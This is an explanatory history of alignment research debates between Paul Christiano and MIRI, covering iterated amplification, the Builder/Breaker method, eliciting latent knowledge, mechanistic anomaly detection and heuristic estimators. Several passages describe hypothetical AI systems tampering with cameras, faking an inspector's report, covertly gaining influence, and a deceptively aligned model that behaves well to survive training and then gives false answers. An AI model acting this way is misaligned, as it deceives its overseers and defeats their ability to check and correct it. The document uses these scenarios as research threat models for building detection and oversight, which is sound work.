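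Christiano argued that people could build prosaic AGI, that nobody would know how to align it, and that building it would not necessarily teach anyone how. He concluded that researchers should work on this case early, since they could already experiment on the training methods. He granted that the work would matter less if AGI arrived by some other route, but he thought the prosaic route had a reasonable chance and that much of what researchers learned would carry over. "Prosaic" refers only to how people build the system, and Christiano wanted methods that would keep working on systems far more capable than people.

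Christiano also wanted an aligned system to be roughly as cheap and capable as an unaligned one, because otherwise less careful developers will overtake the careful ones. MIRI's agenda had not stressed this requirement. In December 2021, on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano said that he and Yudkowsky would largely agree that the core problem is getting a very powerful AI simply to do a mundane task such as fetching a strawberry. He said his insistence on competitiveness was probably the biggest difference between them.

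The strongest AI systems are still trained networks, which so far supports Christiano's view of how people would build powerful AI. That supports his choice of problem, but it isn't evidence that the problem has a solution.

### A funder's doubts and Soares's reply

In 2017 Daniel Dewey published an assessment of MIRI's agent foundations research. He led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had already funded MIRI. He agreed with much of MIRI's case, including that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that there would come a point after which nobody could intervene.

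Christiano doubted that MIRI's theories would describe the systems people actually built. He had looked for a case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or repair a working AI system, and found none. AIXI was the closest example. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that it inspired them, but nobody had used it for any of these purposes. He thought that if such theories were going to apply to advanced AI, some of them should already apply a little to the AI of 2017.

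Dewey also gave weight to other researchers' opinions. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, which thought, after the reviews, that the work would do little to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey knew that this evidence was weaker than it looked, because he believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. He attributed their neglect to social dynamics and poor communication. He did not explain the AI researchers' doubts in the same way, because his own technical advisers had discussed the work with him at length and agreed with the reviewers.

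He estimated that if MIRI's programme matured while little other alignment research took place, it had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% to allow for other research. He preferred training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, largely because of Christiano's writing. He still wanted someone to fund MIRI's work, since few others would do it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

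Soares replied that the danger lay in decisions that look small when designers make them. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He thought a flawed AGI design would more probably produce a system that did not work, or one that its developers could see was misaligned but could not fix in time, than a catastrophe. He expected a better grasp of topics such as logical uncertainty to help with many failures at once, and thought designers would find it hard to improvise this understanding late in a project.

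As precedents, Soares cited Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. He said AIXI had had little influence, partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. His examples show that basic theory has helped people build AI, but they don't show whether this particular kind of theory would fit the networks people were training, which was Dewey's question.

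### The 2018 dispute over amplification

Christiano's main proposal in these years was iterated amplification, which starts with a person and a weak AI assistant. In the amplification step, the person gets many copies of the assistant, splits a hard question into easier ones for them to answer, and combines the answers. In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant to answer as the whole team would, only faster. The person then gets copies of the new assistant, and the process repeats. If she consults ten copies each time and training loses nothing, the first new assistant does the work of a team of 11, the second of 111 and the third of 1,111. Christiano hoped that the assistants would become more capable with each round without acquiring aims of their own, because each learns from a team that a person directs.

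In 2018 Christiano offered money for objections. His *Prize for probable problems* (2018) records $5,000 for a post by Wei Dai, and the discussion around it, on how hard it is to teach corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) in small pieces, and $3,000 for a comment by Eric Langlois on whether amplification can make a system harder to attack. Yudkowsky made the fullest criticism in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's answers between the paragraphs. MIRI also posted the exchange on its site.

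Yudkowsky's main objection was that a team of trustworthy members need not be trustworthy. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and produces replies in perfect Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols. The man doesn't understand the conversation, so he can't use it to order a dish he wants. Similarly, if thousands of good people each carry out one small step of a computation that none of them understands, their goodness has no influence on what the computation does. In the version of Christiano's proposal that Yudkowsky had heard, each simulated person works for a single day. He asked how people who had time to learn only algebra could invent a calculus-based method of training networks, unless they were unknowingly running a program much smarter than themselves.

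Christiano answered that he had never assumed that good parts make a good whole. He thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization (searching for whatever scores best by some measure). He wanted to combine weak assistants in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimization. He agreed that well-meaning assistants could still carry out a harmful search together, and that his scheme would then fail. He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can break difficult thinking into small pieces, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which experiments could settle the question.

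Yudkowsky also worried about how the assistant learns. Developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An assistant that copied a trustworthy person perfectly would avoid this problem, and Yudkowsky thought the idea valuable. But he expected perfect copying to take more ability than the original has. For example, it is harder to build a Go program whose games a scholar could not tell from a historical master's than to build one that beats the master. The imitator would therefore already have to be something like a superintelligence, and nobody would have aligned it.

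Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic. He relied instead on a smarter overseer with some view into the assistant's reasoning, and on methods for finding situations in which the assistant would behave badly. He said he would largely conclude that he was doomed if someone convinced him that either of these was impossible. Yudkowsky thought that one version of the scheme would run a million times slower than an ordinary system. Christiano agreed that a slowdown that large would be unacceptable, and said that even a tenfold slowdown was almost fatal.

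In his first comment in the exchange, Christiano wrote that the difficulties Yudkowsky raised would be a problem for any approach, and that working on decision theory or logical uncertainty instead looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He expected agent foundations to help a little, but the main way he could see it doing more than postponing the problems was "if we plan to eschew large-scale ML altogether" (machine learning). He considered giving up large-scale ML such a serious handicap that he would do it only after becoming quite pessimistic about the direct approach.

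One commenter replied that Christiano had misplaced the disagreement. The commenter understood Soares to expect that any aligned AGI would mix ordinary machine learning with unfamiliar methods, and thought the two disagreed about whether the machine learning of 2018 could solve the central difficulties. The commenter quoted an interview in which Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris that current methods of alignment "do not scale" to general intelligence. Yudkowsky used the evolution analogy there too, pointing out that people ended up with hundreds of smaller goals and no explicit wish to spread their genes. He expected the same of any general intelligence made by a similar process. He thought that if developers could get such a system to put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe, they would have done at least 90% of the work.

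Christiano thought the analogy showed that the problem exists but gave little evidence about how hard it is. Evolution did nothing to prevent such failures, but developers can train a system on cases where the goal they want and a substitute it might learn instead lead to different actions, and they can supervise it with another system that is nearly as capable. He also thought that training an AI to accept correction is more like breeding an animal for docility than breeding it to care about one complicated thing.

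The disagreement therefore depended largely on a prediction about training that neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky could test in 2018. If no practical method makes trained networks safe, Christiano's "handicap" is unavoidable and someone will need a theory of a different kind of system. If one does, much of agent foundations was unnecessary. Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that works to align an AGI, and he urged people to give Christiano as much funding as he could use.

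Research on the prosaic question also took place at MIRI. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020), then a research fellow there, compares schemes, including amplification, that all assume current machine learning. He judges each on outer alignment, inner alignment, and two kinds of competitiveness: whether developers could afford to train the system and whether it would perform well enough once trained.

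### Proposing an algorithm and looking for the story that breaks it

By 2021 Christiano had turned the habit of inviting objections into a method. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a competitive training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. He starts with a proposal, looks for a story in which it produces egregious misalignment or can't compete, changes the proposal to handle that story, and looks again. When a proposal survives, he fills in its details, which usually makes a failure easier to find. When every proposal fails and he has no new ones, he checks the failure stories for contradictions, or tries to combine them into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible.

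Christiano works on the worst plausible case because most safety techniques depend on facts about what networks learn, and nobody knows those facts for future networks. This approach is also quick, since thinking of one way a method could fail takes much less time than finding out how it usually behaves.

Amplification itself is one of his examples. Suppose an AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the action whose video they would rate highest. In Christiano's failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters. It finds a plan that quietly gains influence in ways people can't follow, then uses that influence to show the cameras a fiction that looks better than any real future.

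The natural fix is to give the raters AI assistants, which point out consequences that the raters missed. In Christiano's second story, the AI has learned, in order to predict the videos, about things the cameras never show, such as what code is running on a computer in the room. It learned this through an enormous search over possible models of the world. There seems to be no way to divide that search into pieces for assistants to do, so they can't find out what the AI knows about the computer. If people refuse to use the AI's model, they lose to competitors who do use it. If they use it, they may carry out a plan that hacks the cameras through that computer, and nobody can tell. Christiano counts this as a failure of the whole family of methods. Yudkowsky had also doubted that small pieces of work add up to the understanding in the whole, so Christiano concedes part of his complaint here,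 though he reaches the difficulty by a different argument.

A failure story can also turn out to be impossible. One later proposal searches for a model of the world that people can understand. As a failure story for it, Christiano imagined an AI that simulates everything atom by atom. This was impossible, since the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. He then replaced the atoms with concepts that are simpler but alien to people. This brought the difficulty back, so he returned to improving the proposal.

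Many people told Christiano that such stories were too strange, because no real network would learn anything so tidy. He replied that a method that can't handle simple reasoning is unlikely to handle messy reasoning. He cited cryptography as a precedent, since its founders began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and gradually arrived at exact definitions. He admitted that a story about the world can never be as precise as the hard cases that computer scientists build for their algorithms.

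In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to Christiano calling egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure. He thought this would mislead newcomers, because both men agreed that simple training schemes would produce it by default. Christiano changed the wording but kept the intuition that if he wrote some code and it began searching for clever ways to kill him, he would conclude that he had made an avoidable mistake. Another reader pointed out that most conceivable bridges would fall down, yet real bridges rarely collapse on the day they open. The reply was that nobody can yet sketch the AI equivalent of a bridge that would stay up.

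Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looks sound on paper. He also thought there might be an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, so he wanted experimental work to go on at the same time.

### Demski applies the method to agent foundations

ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, presented the method as a dialogue between a Builder who proposes and a Breaker who objects. Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, applied the method to MIRI's work on deconfusion. He writes that when people play this game with the whole alignment problem, words such as "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs" keep coming up. If a Builder can't state an assumption without one of these words, and the Breaker can't tell whether the assumption holds, then confusion about that word is blocking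 progress. This gives a reason to study one concept before another, which MIRI's general case for deconfusion had not clearly given.

Demski's example of good work is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at MIRI. A quantilizer starts from a range of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from the top-scoring few percent instead of taking the best-scoring action. Suppose a random action from the range has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Even if every catastrophic action scores well, a random pick from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. For the top 0.01%, that limit rises to 1 in 100. The theory defines "too much optimization" exactly, in order to support a particular guarantee.

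A commenter complained that the game leads researchers to assume that each speculative danger is real, which confines them to a small and contorted corner of the possible solutions. His example was an agent that gets rewards for approaching a diamond. It might learn to care about diamonds or about the process that hands out the rewards. The Breaker raises the second possibility and the group drops simple reward training, when it could have run experiments to learn which training conditions lead to which result. Demski answered that the Builder is free to make that argument, and he wondered whether the fault lay in how people apply the method. The commenter has a point about questions that experiments can easily settle, where a plausible counterexample is a reason to run the experiment before giving up a method.

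### Optimization as seen from outside

Christiano also thinks that researchers will need clearer concepts. He told Filan that they should keep designing an algorithm until they see exactly what they want from a concept such as optimization or bounded rationality (good reasoning with limited computing power), and can then state what a theory of it has to do. He finds it scary to start with the theory, because many of these subjects probably have no complete theory, and someone who sets out just to understand optimization can't tell which answers matter. In his own work he never stops to study optimization as such. When a familiar concept comes up, he reads what others have written about it and carries on with the algorithm.

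In the same interview, he described his own working notion of optimization, which is relative to what an observer knows. His example was a single output bit, and the numbers used here are invented. A computer is about to output 0 or 1, and one of the two values would lead to human extinction. Ana, an observer, doesn't know which, so she gives each a 50% chance of being the dangerous one. Let D be the dangerous value and B the output.

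Suppose first that the computer tosses a fair coin. If someone tells Ana that the output is 1, she learns nothing about which value is dangerous, and she still thinks there is a 50% chance that it is 1. Now suppose the bit comes from a trained network and that, from what she knows of its training, Ana expects it to output the dangerous value nine times out of ten. If she hears that the output is 1, then by Bayes' rule

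P(D = 1 | B = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Before seeing the network's output, Ana thought that outputting a 1 had a 50% chance of leading to extinction. Now she thinks the chance is 90%, purely because the network output a 1. In Christiano's sense, the bit is optimized for extinction from Ana's point of view.

Hearing the output has changed her mind about what a 1 does, but her overall estimate of extinction is still 90%, because she already expected the network to choose badly. Filan pointed out that if an observer is certain of disaster, nothing the system does can raise her estimate of it, so it might seem that the system isn't optimizing for disaster. Christiano answered that she is still uncertain which messages the system will send and which lead to disaster, and that by optimization he means the link between these two uncertainties.

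Ben, an engineer, has read the wiring and knows that 1 is the dangerous value. He learns nothing new about that from the output, so from his point of view the bit is not optimized for extinction. He doesn't need the concept, because he can block every 1. Carla has seen different records of the training and expects the network to output the safe value nine times out of ten. When she hears that the output is 1, her estimate that a 1 is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%. Ana and Carla disagree about what the same bit is optimized for, and Christiano accepts that there is no fact of the matter beyond what each of them thinks.

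Agents in MIRI's formal work have goals whether or not anyone is observing them, and their beliefs and desires are separate parts. Christiano doubts that a network would divide so neatly. He expects many fragmented parts that could be described as beliefs and many that could be described as optimizing. His account doesn't require anyone to find a goal inside the network, and he would be content with a system that had no intentions at all. He fears an algorithm whose outputs are unusually valuable and unusually dangerous, both for reasons its user doesn't understand. The user must then either lose profit to competitors by declining the outputs or risk disaster with each one she accepts.

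Under this notion, a faulty chip that happened to favour the dangerous value would also count as optimized, which suits a designer who wants to prevent disaster from any cause. But the notion leaves out something MIRI wants. Ana's 90% came from what she already knew about the training, and she can't use the notion to get such a figure from the network itself. Nor can she infer whether the network would try another route if someone blocked its first attempt, as an agent with a goal would and a faulty chip would not.

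### When the need for a concept comes too late

Postponing a theory of agents until one is needed is less risky than it sounds, because Christiano expects to discover the need by analyzing proposals on paper. A story about how a proposal could fail can show that it depends on an unclear concept years before anyone builds the system. Cryptography and the quantilizer both support his view, since in each case researchers could describe a failure in ordinary words before they had the formal concept. Informal stories about lost secrets eventually led to exact definitions in cryptography, and the quantilizer is a theory of limited optimization with a specific purpose.

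The advice is weaker where they can't. A Breaker tells stories with the concepts he has, so a proposal can survive just because nobody has the idea that would expose its flaw. Demski's habit of watching for recurring words helps only with words already in use, so it won't turn up an idea that nobody has named.

Researchers could also discover that they need a theory too late to develop it. Dewey expected them to notice a lack of basic theory through failures in earlier, weaker systems. He made an exception for failures that appear only once a system is very capable, of which deceptive alignment is the standard example. Some concepts also take years to develop. Logical induction came two years after MIRI's agenda called for such a theory, and it was still impractical. Christiano told Filan that one to five years would probably pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes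 human labour obsolete, and he thought Yudkowsky would expect about a month. If the need for a theory first appeared during that interval, developing the theory could easily take longer than the time left.

Christiano drew his advice mostly from computer science, where people design algorithms and run into their limits, and he guessed that it might fit less well in fields where people observe nature. Work on trained networks involves both design and observation. Developers choose the training procedure and then have to examine what it produced, and some of what they find may not correspond to any step in an algorithm they were trying to write.

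By the time of the interview, Christiano had spent about three months on one failure story, in which an AI tampers with the cameras that people use to check on it. He expected to know by the end of 2022 whether his theoretical work was making progress, and he was ready to wind it down if it wasn't.

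## 2021 to 2022: ARC turns to explaining and estimating computations

ARC's first technical report, published in December 2021, was about Christiano's failure story of tampered cameras. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how developers could train a model to report facts that it has worked out but that no camera shows, a problem known as ELK. (Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and Mark Xu at ARC.) Over the following year ARC largely stopped trying to make a model answer questions and looked instead for explanations of its outputs. This led to the mathematical problem of how to make a sound estimate of a quantity that nobody can calculate exactly.

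### A diamond in a vault

The example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the equipment, so an AI system operates it for her. As in Christiano's earlier story, one part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system searches for a sequence whose video people would rate highly.

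The search might settle on a sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good. Adding cameras or sending someone to look would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors are thinking of AI systems capable enough to stop that person and fake her report. They also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

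They would rather ask the predictor. If it correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, its calculation must somewhere reflect the tampering, and in that sense it knows about the tampering. Whether the diamond is in the room is an ordinary fact about the world, so they can ask about it without working out what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. Developers could give the predictor a second output, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. If the owner asks whether the diamond will still be on its pedestal and the reporter answers "no", she rejects the plan without needing to understand how the theft would have worked.

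### Two reporters with the same score

Developers can't train the reporter on the hard cases, because nobody knows the right answers. The obvious plan is to train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault so that people can follow everything that happens and answer questions about thousands of videos. The developers hope the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI does things people can't follow.

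To see how this could fail, Christiano and his co-authors suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, so that learning the value of one changes the probabilities of others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each position in space. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

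The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator. It finds which of the predictor's positions holds the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. But training could also produce a human simulator, which uses only the video and the actions to calculate what a person who saw them would believe. It ignores everything else the predictor has worked out about the room. If a thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

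In the training cases, a careful person's beliefs are always true, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers and get the same score. Training to improve the score therefore doesn't favour the translator. If the labels contained human errors, training would favour the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get ten wrong. A perfect translator disagrees with those ten labels, but a perfect simulator makes the same ten mistakes and matches every label.

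Collecting cleverer data doesn't solve the problem in the worst case. For example, one person could operate the vault and try to fool another, then say what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets this case wrong, and the translator gets it right. But a reporter that reasons with human concepts more thoroughly than any person, and checks as many of the 100 weaknesses as it can, also gets it right. This reporter can match the translator in training and fail later, when the AI's plan depends on something that people have no concept for. Christiano and his co-authors also consider giving people AI assistants, and having people adopt whatever new concepts best predict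 the videos, but conclude that neither is enough.

### Penalties that favour honesty only sometimes

Since the two reporters can give identical answers in training, developers might distinguish them by their internal computations. They could add a penalty to the score for some feature that the simulator has and the translator lacks.

One candidate is complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose it takes a million parameters to describe the simulator. If the predictor represents the room as a collection of objects, the translator might take a thousand parameters, and the penalty favours it. If the predictor represents the room as atoms and fields, "the diamond" may be a complicated function of billions of variables. The translator might then take ten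 million parameters, and the penalty favours the simulator. (These numbers are also invented, but the simulator's size depends only on people, and the translator's has no obvious limit.)

Another candidate penalizes a reporter for relying on results that come late in the predictor's calculation. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips after he has left. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that he takes the diamond, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether anyone will see the rip. The counterexample is a more careful thief, who disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Once he has disabled the camera, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether he will take it, so the simulator can answer before the translator.

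A penalty on computing time looked more promising. The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, but the simulator has to work out for itself what a person would infer. The penalty fails if the training questions require only easy reasoning, though Christiano and his co-authors couldn't rule out a set of questions hard enough to make it work. They also considered checking a reporter's answers to many similar questions for inconsistencies, but suspected that a dishonest reporter could learn to answer consistently.

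None of ARC's proposals worked in every case. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution that works in the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### The parts of MIRI's agenda that ELK sets aside

ARC announced the report in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. It also notes a close connection with ontology identification, the problem of locating a familiar concept in an unfamiliar model. MIRI had raised that problem with its example of a system built to make diamond, whose designers needed to locate the concept of diamond to give the system a goal. In ELK, people need to locate a concept to ask a question, and the predictor may have no goal.

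Christiano and colleagues explicitly set aside clarifying agency or corrigibility, worrying about the incentives of powerful optimizers, looking for milder forms of optimization, and specifying counterfactuals or an adequate decision theory. These topics cover a large part of what MIRI had worked on since 2014. The researchers expect some of these problems to come up again during work on ELK and, in line with Christiano's usual advice, prefer to wait until then to address them.

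Christiano had nevertheless come to the problem through a worry about agents, that gradient descent would produce a capable system with aims of its own. He considered learning what such a system knows without training the system itself, but its knowledge might be in concepts that people can't use. In the ELK report, he and his coauthors were unsure whether ontology identification, the part of ELK about concepts, made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty. This was partly because they did not know whether their approach to predictors that contain optimizers would work. If the figure is near 5%, setting agents aside left out much of the difficulty.

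### Looking good for the usual reason

Christiano's favourite approach in the report was to examine why a reporter's answers agree with one another. A translator's answers about the camera, the pedestal and the thief agree because they all describe the same room, while a simulator's agree because the same imaginary observer would believe them all. During 2022 ARC moved almost entirely to this approach. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that November, Christiano described the version he had worked out with Xu, which can work without a reporter.

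On footage where the diamond really is safe, the predictor keeps forecasting an extremely specific pattern. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it stays the same from one moment to the next. One explanation is that developers trained the predictor to match reality, and real diamonds behave like this. Christiano wants an explanation that leaves out the training. The finished network's fixed parameters and its inputs determine everything it does, so there should be some account of how the arithmetic produces the pattern. If the predictor simulates physics, the account might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.

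Developers could then take a new input for which the predictor also forecasts a safe-looking diamond, and check whether the same account explains that forecast. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but only because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light the same way. Even an atom-for-atom replica would not fit the original account. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, but the swap was a huge disturbance that happened to leave the same arrangement behind. Christiano suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing for the normal reason, it seems fair to say that nobody has stolen it.

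In mechanistic anomaly detection, developers measure some number f(x) on a model's output for an input x, and E[f] is its average over a trusted training set. For a new input x*, they want to know how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in training. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs, this method looks for strange processing, which can occur even on an input that looks ordinary. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, describes the aim as detecting bad behaviour without having to know exactly what it looks like.

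Christiano sketches a test that is deliberately cautious about what counts as normal. Suppose the diamond looks safe in training for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases), a clever defence stops the thief (9.99%), or someone has tampered with the camera (0.01%). The developers can tell these reasons apart but don't know which are good. They do know that they prepared the data carefully enough to keep bad reasons below 0.1% of cases, so any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of cases might be the complete set of good ones. The only two such sets are all three reasons together and the first two alone. The test flags a new input unless both sets explain why the diamond looks safe. It therefore flags tampering, which only the full set explains, and passes a clever defence, which both sets explain.

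If thieves hardly ever came during training, and successful defences made up only 0.05% of cases, the developers could leave out defences and still cover more than 99.9% of cases. The test would then flag a successful defence just as it flags tampering. Christiano considers this a severe problem, since the owner may want the AI to protect the diamond in a way that nobody has seen before. His tentative solution adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When any defence succeeds, the diamond's presence makes both the camera and the plate look normal. When a thief tampers with both, the two readings have no common cause more recent than the thief's plan. Developers could therefore look for the most recent common cause of the two readings. ARC put this idea aside until it had a clearer definition of an explanation.

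The same method might catch deceptive alignment. Christiano imagines a model that developers train to predict videos but that wants to maximize paperclips. During training it predicts accurately to survive, so its outputs vary with what it believes about each video. Once in use, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, so its outputs vary with its strategy. Developers who could tell these two kinds of variation apart could shut the model down and retrain it on the input that exposed it. Christiano concedes that this isn't enough if a temporary shutdown would itself be catastrophic, or if nobody can supply the right answer for that input.

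Neither ELK nor mechanistic anomaly detection requires anyone to find out what the model wants. In ELK, the owner asks where the diamond is. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the owner checks whether the usual mechanism produced the picture. This approach is broader than a search for bad goals, because it could also flag a predictor that has no goals and has started to go wrong in some new way. However, a flag reveals little about the danger. In the paperclip example, the model's predictions are normally accurate partly because it wants to survive and make paperclips. The test can detect the change in strategy, but it would not have flagged the goal, which was there before the change.

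### Estimates that someone can overturn

All of this depends on a definition of "explanation" that ARC did not have. A mathematical proof would certainly count, but nobody expects to prove that a complicated predictor will keep diamonds where they are. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a weaker kind of argument, one that leads to a reasonable estimate where a proof is out of reach. (Eric Neyman was also at ARC.)

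Their model is the way mathematicians reason about prime numbers. A twin prime pair is a pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. But a random number up to N is prime with a probability of roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would be true with a probability of about 1/(ln N)². There would then be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N, a number that grows without limit. Multiplying the two probabilities is an instance of the presumption of independence, which is the default of treating quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to relate them. For averages the rule is

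E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

Christiano and his co-authors credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating this rule in essentially the same form. They wanted to make it precise enough for a computer to apply.

The same reasoning predicts, with 100% probability, infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. This is wrong, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The 100% accounted for bad luck in how the primes fall, but not for a connection that nobody had noticed yet. For twin primes, the corrections known so far raise the estimate by about 30%, mostly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime. A further connection could still change the estimate completely. A valid proof rules out every such connection, including those nobody has thought of, which makes it permanent but also usually much harder to find.

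"Formalizing the presumption of independence" uses Fermat's last theorem to show how estimates change one step at a time. For a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, the presumption of independence gives a 2.8% chance that any solution exists in positive whole numbers. Checking one small case by hand lowers this to 2.3%. Noticing that each solution produces larger ones by multiplication lowers it to 1.4%, and two corrections for how fourth powers are distributed raise it to 1.7% and then 2.2%. For cubes, the first estimate is that a solution almost certainly exists. But a formula turns any solution into another, and careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from nearly 100% to 0%. The presumption of independence also correctly predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has infinitely many solutions,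 spread very thinly. Euler had conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and answers "true", "false" or "don't know". Christiano and his co-authors want a similar program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity X and any number of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and always returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It has to accept several arguments at once because none of them settles the question. If Alice has a reason to think X is large and Bob has a reason to think it is small, the estimator has to consider both. They want it to have six properties.

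- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- If someone can prove that X is at least zero, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at zero or above, whatever other arguments people add.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
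- If no argument gives a reason to relate X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The properties for irrelevant and unrelated quantities are informal, and in 2022 ARC knew of no estimator that had all six properties. One simple estimator that fails returns the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that anyone has proved possible for X. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimate for AB is then ½, although two unrelated coin tosses would suggest ¼. The estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also ½. Exactly one of these four products must equal 1 and the rest must equal 0, so their sum is 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

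ARC's researchers gave up one attractive property, that every valid argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of A + B + C is 0. Someone proves that A = 1, so the estimate rises to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the argument has doubled the error. Someone who wants to mislead can deliberately look for arguments like this. ARC's later paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

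### Three signs

A small calculation shows how the default estimate works and how an argument corrects it. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent fair signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Define

y₁ = x₁x₂, y₂ = x₂x₃, y₃ = x₁x₃.

Each y is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it averages 0. Any two of them are uncorrelated. For example, y₁y₂ = x₁x₂x₂x₃ = x₁x₃, because x₂ × x₂ is always 1, and x₁x₃ averages 0, which equals the product of the averages of y₁ and y₂. With no sign of any relation among the three, the default estimate for the average of y₁y₂y₃ is 0 × 0 × 0 = 0.

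Then someone notices that each x appears exactly twice in the full product:

y₁y₂y₃ = x₁²x₂²x₃² = 1.

The product is always 1, so the correct average is 1. The table shows all four possibilities, which are equally likely.

| Signs of the x's | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₁y₂y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| x₁ differs from the others | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| x₂ differs from the others | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
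| x₃ differs from the others | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The estimate of 0 was reasonable given only how the y's behave singly and in pairs, but one more fact overturned it. The new value is final because in this case the correction is a proof. In a trained network, most corrections would not be proofs, so a later argument could change them again.

Covariance propagation, one of the estimators that Christiano and his co-authors describe, tracks the average of every intermediate value and the correlation of every pair. It would still give 0 here. It first multiplies y₁ by y₂ and gets an average of 0. It then has to estimate how this product varies with y₃, which is a three-way relation, from information about pairs. Its rule again gives 0, even though y₁y₂ equals y₃. Christiano and his co-authors thought that extending the presumption of independence consistently to cases like this was the largest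 difficulty in moving from proofs to heuristic arguments.

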